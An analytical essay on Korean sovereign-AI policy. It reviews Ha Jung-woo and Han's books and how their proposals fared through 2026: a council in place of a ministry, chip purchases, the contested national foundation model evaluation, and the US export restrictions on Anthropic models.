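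Korea is also short of AI specialists. Ha and Han write that nearly all of the best doctoral graduates of Seoul National University and KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, go abroad, mostly to the United States, for better pay, better colleagues and free use of GPUs (pp. 334–335). "Nearly all" may be an exaggeration, but the government has since conceded that Korea loses more AI specialists than it gains. Ha and Han want to attract the very best first and put quality ahead of numbers, which explains much of what they propose.

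### The proposals

Ha's first proposal is a Ministry of AI and Digital Innovation. According to the Korea Economic Daily, he thinks the biggest problem in how Korea governs AI is that no one has authority over the whole strategy, from planning to budget to execution. In his view, another AI division inside the science ministry would not be enough, and raising the science minister to deputy prime minister without real powers would achieve nothing because other ministries would ignore the minister's instructions. The new ministry would work like a company's chief AI officer and oversee how every other ministry adopts AI. It would also need a senior counterpart in the presidential office, but Ha, who had become a presidential secretary himself by the time the book went on sale, considers presidential secretaries mere assistants who can't take responsibility for carrying out policy.

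CSIS supports the diagnosis, finding that ministries' roles in AI were unclear and might overlap. But a new minister would have no more inherent authority over colleagues than the science minister has, even with a budget for the ministry's own programmes. The plan would work only if the ministry also controlled what other ministries spend on AI, which the finance ministry would probably resist. The National AI Strategy Council's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a lighter arrangement, in use by February 2026, in which the AI secretary chaired a council of vice-ministers responsible for AI.

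The most expensive proposal is to secure 500,000 of the most advanced AI chips by 2030, in data centres that the state and private companies would build together and the companies would run. President Lee pledged 50,000, according to Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*. The European Union's 2025 gigafactory plan was for up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each, so Ha was proposing that Korea alone match the EU's maximum total.

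Nvidia rates its DGX B200, a server with eight of its newest chips as of mid-2025, at up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Half a million chips would draw about 900 megawatts, or roughly 1.1 gigawatts with a fifth added for cooling and other losses. One of Korea's newest nuclear reactors produces about 1.4 gigawatts. If the chips ran at full power all year, they would use a little under 2 per cent of the country's electricity.

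Korea could generate that much power, but finding sites and building power lines for it by 2030 would be harder. Daum's *South Korea to pour $735 bn into developing sovereign AI* reported that on the day of Ha's appointment, SK Group and Amazon Web Services announced what would be the country's largest AI data centre, in the industrial city of Ulsan. It was planned at about 100 megawatts, so the book's target would take eleven centres of that size. As in Ulsan, "private operation" can mean having an American partner, which gives Korea the computing power but may allow American authorities to demand the data.

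Ha calls a National Superintelligence Research Institute essential. It would let the country's top AI experts work only on AGI, and it would address the complaint about graduates because it could offer them colleagues and chips at home. Few public institutes can match the pay at American laboratories, but time is a bigger obstacle. Ha estimates that AGI could arrive as early as 2028, when a new institute would hardly have finished hiring, and the 500,000 chips are not due until 2030, the end of his window. The institute makes more sense as a way to keep researchers in Korea over a decade or two, which is a good reason to build it but has little to do with reaching AGI first.

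Ha's last two proposals concern defence. He wants a corps of AI specialist officers, which would give the armed forces technical talent they now struggle to attract. This is probably the easiest of his ideas to carry out, since Korea has conscription and already commissions some science graduates to do military research. He would also put 20 per cent of the defence research budget, which is roughly 5 trillion won a year, into a separate AI fund of about 1 trillion won. AI projects would then not have to compete with ships and missiles for money, but unless the whole budget grew, those programmes would lose a fifth of their research money. The fund would also need rules, because Korea's main AI law excludes defence and national security, and CSIS found no clear legal basis for using AI in either.

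## How the books were received and what became of their proposals

### Endorsements and press coverage

Much of the published praise for *AI War* came from people who already knew Ha through work. Of the seven endorsers named in the publisher's description, Chang Byoung-tak had supervised Ha's doctorate at Seoul National University, Kim Sung-hoon had led Naver's Clova AI team before founding the start-up Upstage, and Koh Jin chaired the presidential committee on which Ha served. A fourth, Park Tae-woong, who also endorsed the sequel, chaired Hanbit Media, which belongs to the same publishing group as HanbitBiz. These four were qualified to judge Ha's knowledge of the subject, but they were not disinterested.

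The sequel had more powerful supporters. Its sales description names Kwak Noh-jung, who runs the memory-chip maker SK hynix, and Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker who had worked at Google. It also claims that the first book caused a huge stir in 2023, but there seem to be few independent reviews of either book.

The newspapers mostly reported the contents. Asia Business Daily's 2023 column consists of a short introduction and three extracts. The headline is about where Korea stands, but the extracts are about talking to machines, the energy that AI chips use and the poor prospects of mid-sized AI companies. The column leaves out Korea's ranking and the argument about data sovereignty, so its readers could not judge the book's main case.

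In July 2025 the Korea Economic Daily read the sequel as a guide to what the new AI secretary would do. It listed the main proposals, starting with the new ministry, and mentioned that Ha wrote the book while he was at Naver Cloud. It quoted no other expert and didn't ask what any of the proposals would cost.

Critics have paid more attention to sovereign AI as a slogan than to the books. In July 2026 a column in the weekly Hankyoreh 21 warned that patriotism and talk of international competition were hiding a loss of data rights and of democratic control over AI. The warning fits the 2023 book's case for data sovereignty. A week later Choi (2026) took the other side in *"Borrowed AI" Has Become a Bomb*, published in the Electronic Times, arguing that the question is now who can cut off access to AI rather than which model is the most powerful.

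### A council in place of a ministry

The government did not set up the Ministry of AI and Digital Innovation. Instead, it made the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a deputy prime minister, a step Ha had called meaningless without real authority. ZDNet Korea reported in August 2026 that under this arrangement the presidential office coordinates the ministries, the National AI Strategy Council sets long-term strategy, and the science ministry carries out policy.

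On 31 August, his first day as the council's standing vice chairman, Ha told reporters that the AI secretary's office was purely a staff body and that the council got things done. So a year after the reform, he and a newspaper disagreed about who carries out AI policy. Ha had wanted a new ministry to end this confusion.

He said the council can make ministries act through the government's annual evaluation of ministries, which now covers their work on AI, and by commenting on AI spending. The Ministry of Planning and Budget still draws up the budget. The council falls short of the standard that Ha set for the new ministry in 2025. According to Seo (2026), in *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year*, the science ministry alone accounts for 57 per cent of the proposed 2027 AI budget.

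The council has one advantage over the ministry that Ha wanted. The president chairs it, and ministers will find the president's instructions harder to ignore than a colleague's. This works only while the president takes an interest and somebody runs the council from day to day, and the council had no standing vice chairman for four months of 2026.

Ha contributed to the leadership gap when he resigned as AI secretary in April 2026 to run for a parliamentary seat in Busan, a race he lost. At the end of May, Park (2026) reported in *AI Policy Round Table* that a panel of experts approved of the government's first year of AI policy but wanted more of the benefits to reach small and mid-sized firms. The headline also called for reorganising the role of the policy's "control tower". When Ha returned in a reshuffle, he said his main regret about the council's first year was that urgent work had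 stalled while its leadership was missing. Lee Hae-min, who had endorsed the sequel, became AI secretary in the same reshuffle.

### Chips, research and defence

The government is buying AI chips, but on a much smaller scale than Ha proposed. Seo reported that the 2027 budget proposal included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, on top of the 50,000 chips President Lee had pledged. If the government gets all 60,000, it will have 12 per cent of the 500,000 that Ha wanted by 2030. The real gap is smaller, because his target included chips that private companies would pay for and the newer chips are more powerful than those he had in mind in 2025.

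The budget proposal works out at 385 million won per chip, presumably including some of the surrounding equipment. At that price, the full target of 500,000 chips would cost about 193 trillion won. The whole national budget for 2027 is 825 trillion won, as Cho (2026) reported in *825 Trillion Won Budget Meets the Deadline*, so private companies would have to pay for most of the chips. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December after cutting 6.2 trillion won from the proposal and adding 10.3 trillion elsewhere, so the final amount for chips may differ from the amount Seo reported.

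Ha concedes that Korea still has too few GPUs. He also considers it risky to depend entirely on one supplier and wants data centres to use Korean AI chips. He thinks building permits are among the most urgent obstacles, and that money alone will not remove them.

The National Superintelligence Research Institute does not appear among the action plan's twelve strategic areas or the main items of the 2027 budget proposal. The budget proposal would give 25 billion won to a programme for "frontier talent" in generative AI, less than 1 per cent of the amount for new chips. Other programmes pay for AI universities and graduate schools, which train people but don't stop the best of them from leaving.

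Defence is one of the plan's twelve areas, but including it commits the government to much less than the separate defence AI fund that Ha wanted. It is unclear what has become of the proposals for that fund and for the corps of AI specialist officers.

### Eighteen days without Mythos

In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls after 18 days. The restrictions were better evidence for Ha's argument about dependence than anything in either book. Claude Mythos had already alarmed the security industry by finding a software flaw that people had missed for 27 years, and a government worried about cyberattacks has an obvious reason to decide who may use such a model.

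Ha discussed the controls on 18 July at a business forum on Jeju Island. According to Financial News, he said that governments were starting to manage AI as a strategic asset, as they had once managed nuclear weapons, and that a country needed at least one excellent model of its own to cope. In 2025 he had used the nuclear comparison to describe the power a country would gain by getting AGI first. His Jeju version, about what a country loses when someone else controls the supply, is more modest and much easier to defend.

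The episode shows that foreign customers can lose access to a leading model at short notice, for reasons they cannot control. How much a Korean model would have helped depends on the customer. A bank that used Fable 5 to answer routine questions could probably have managed for 18 days with a weaker model, either a Korean one or an open one from abroad. A security team that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems would have needed a model close to the frontier.

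On 31 August, Ha said that anyone who thinks foreign open models are enough will see no need for Korea to develop frontier AI. But he expects unequal access to the best AI to lead to unequal competitiveness in nearly every industry. This is a good argument for a Korean model that is better than the open ones, but it gives little reason to build one that only equals them, except as a safeguard in case foreign developers stop releasing theirs.

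### The national foundation model project

The government is trying to produce such a model through the national foundation model project. The science ministry gives competing teams GPUs, evaluates their models in rounds and eliminates some teams each time so that the rest get more GPUs. Four teams reached the second evaluation. On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance and that the start-up Motif Technologies had been eliminated.

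Motif had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times' Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives it 47 points and puts Upstage second with 37, not the 42 that Edaily had listed. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry had published only averages and gaps, which Ahn (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SKT and Upstage Are the Final Three*:

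| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

These figures help to explain how Motif could lose. It was ten points ahead of the next team on the international index, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores was only four points in the ministry's benchmark tests and five for users' opinions. The best team technically could therefore lose more points with users than it had gained on the tests.

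A ministry official defended the weighting in Seo (2026), *Bae Kyung-hoon: "We Will Review How We Evaluate the Models"*. The experts gave up to 15 of their 35 points for usefulness, up from 10 before, and the users' 25 points were also for usefulness, so it counted for 40 points in all, as much as the benchmark tests. The teams had agreed to this in advance. The ministry was trying to serve two aims with a single score. The weighting makes sense for getting Korean companies to use Korean models, but raw ability should count for more if the aim is protection against losing access to the best foreign ones.

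Motif's request for the detailed scores was reasonable. Bae had headed LG AI Research before he joined the government, and LG advanced with the lowest index score of the four. That is a good reason to publish the detailed scores, though it is not evidence that he influenced the result. Motif was not readmitted, and in early October the ministry was still planning the third evaluation for the same three teams.

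Bae also expressed doubts. On 27 August he said that developers still found the models lacking, and asked whether an evaluation designed a year and a half earlier could suit a field that changes every three to six months. The third evaluation will use a "moving target", which the ministry will adjust with the teams as the technology changes. A month later Bae wrote on Facebook that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open models, and that the project should now aim for models that people choose over the Chinese ones.

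Ha also wanted the project reviewed. According to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, he asked whether it was still true to its purpose, whether it remained viable and how it could narrow the gap with the leading models. On 8 September he said that neither evaluation had been fully satisfactory. The programme he was criticising had begun while he was AI secretary. By the time he spoke, the government had put about 200 billion won into it, according to *National Model Project Under Review* (2026) in Herald Business's US edition.

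The government responded with a second, much larger programme. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained it to reporters on 2 October, as Ahn (2026) reports in *Ryu Je-myung: "The Model Project Will Continue"*. The state would invest about 4.7 trillion won in developing a frontier model and expect private investors to match it. Most of the state's share seems to be the same money that the budget proposal sets aside for chips and training data. Ryu said that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources, and that handing out a thousand GPUs at a time would not close the gap. The original project will continue alongside the new programme. ZDNet Korea expects the original project's third evaluation in February 2027, after which two teams will remain. Neither will automatically get a place in the new programme.

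Officials have not settled how good the new model has to be. The Electronic Times reported that the government wanted to surpass the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but thought Korea could aim to come close to the best Chinese models. Anyone can already download many of those for free. If Korea spends nearly 10 trillion won of public and private money to approach their level, it will gain independence and skills, but its companies will get little they can't already use.

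Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, told Bae in parliament on 6 October that the project had achieved far too little given its publicity. *Bae Kyung-hoon: "The Model Project Is Producing Results"* (Seo and Ahn, 2026) reports the minister's reply that the second evaluation had confirmed that Korea ranked third in the world in AI. His reply had some merit, but the highest Korean score on the index belonged to the company his ministry had just eliminated.

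The government is also trying to create demand through its "AI for Everyone" programme, which will offer chatbots and agents built on Korean models to the public. Three groups of companies, which include Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, will provide them. The 2027 proposal gives the programme 250 billion won, which officials expect to cover up to ten million users a day. In Ahn (2026), *Ha Jung-woo: "AI's Golden Time Lasts Until 2030"*, Ha hopes that data from these conversations will improve the models, that better models will attract more users, and that people will eventually pay enough for the state to withdraw.

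The plan is close to what Ha and Han wanted in 2023, a Korean assistant that learns from Korean users, except that the state now pays for it. It also makes the worry about data rights in Hankyoreh 21 a practical one, because the plan works only if the companies can train their models on what citizens type.

### From independence to being indispensable

Since the summer of 2026 Ha has talked less about having a Korean model and more about making other countries need Korea. On Jeju he said the country's two strongest assets were memory chips and its manufacturers' data. When the president nominated him to the council on 30 August, he wrote on Facebook that Korea could become a country the global AI supply chain cannot do without. He also listed Korea's experience in running power grids and its position as third in frontier AI as strengths. *National AI Strategy Council's Second Term* (Park,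 2026) reports that the council adopted the goal of making Korea indispensable at its first anniversary on 8 September.

His definition of sovereign AI has widened to match. In a lecture on 2 September he said that it covers everything from electricity to the use of AI in industry, not just a model that understands Korean language and culture. He argued that since Korea cannot do all this alone, it should develop its strengths and find foreign partners for the rest, on terms it helps set. This definition is so broad that almost any industrial policy could count as sovereign AI.

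Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and customers can't easily replace them. Korea's strength in memory didn't stop the United States from restricting the Anthropic models in June. To use memory as a bargaining tool, Korea would have to threaten to withhold it, which would hurt its exporters at once. It would also hurt Korea's AI companies, which buy Nvidia GPUs that contain Korean memory.

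The case for manufacturing data is less certain. Ha believes this data is why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants partnerships with Korean manufacturers. Skilled workers, many of them ageing employees of small regional firms, have much of the most useful knowledge, and nobody has written it down. Ha wants the government to help record it before they retire, which is worth doing whatever happens in the AI race. But the data gives Korea an advantage over foreign companies only if the manufacturers don't hand it over to those companies in partnerships.

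Ha also wants Korea to export what its data centres produce. He calls them factories for tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. He imagines the data centres controlling robots in shipyards and car plants around the world. Renting the buildings to American companies would leave too little of the profit in Korea, so he would require operators to use Korean chips and provide cheap computing to local schools and start-ups. The undersea cables are a weak point, and Ha compared them to an unpaved road with one or two lanes.

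Ha has not changed his mind about the race itself. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies warned publicly that AI could outgrow human control, and on 1 October the council held a seminar on whether to slow down. Ha said at the seminar that Korea had no choice but to acquire safe frontier AI. Kim Sung-hoon of Upstage, one of the first book's endorsers, wanted Korea to have self-improving AI before considering a slowdown. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, warned that the categories in existing rules were inadequate for managing the risks of frontier models. Lee Han-ul, a vice president of the security company AIM Intelligence, asked for the means to test and control AI models independently in Korea, which would probably cost far less than building a frontier model.
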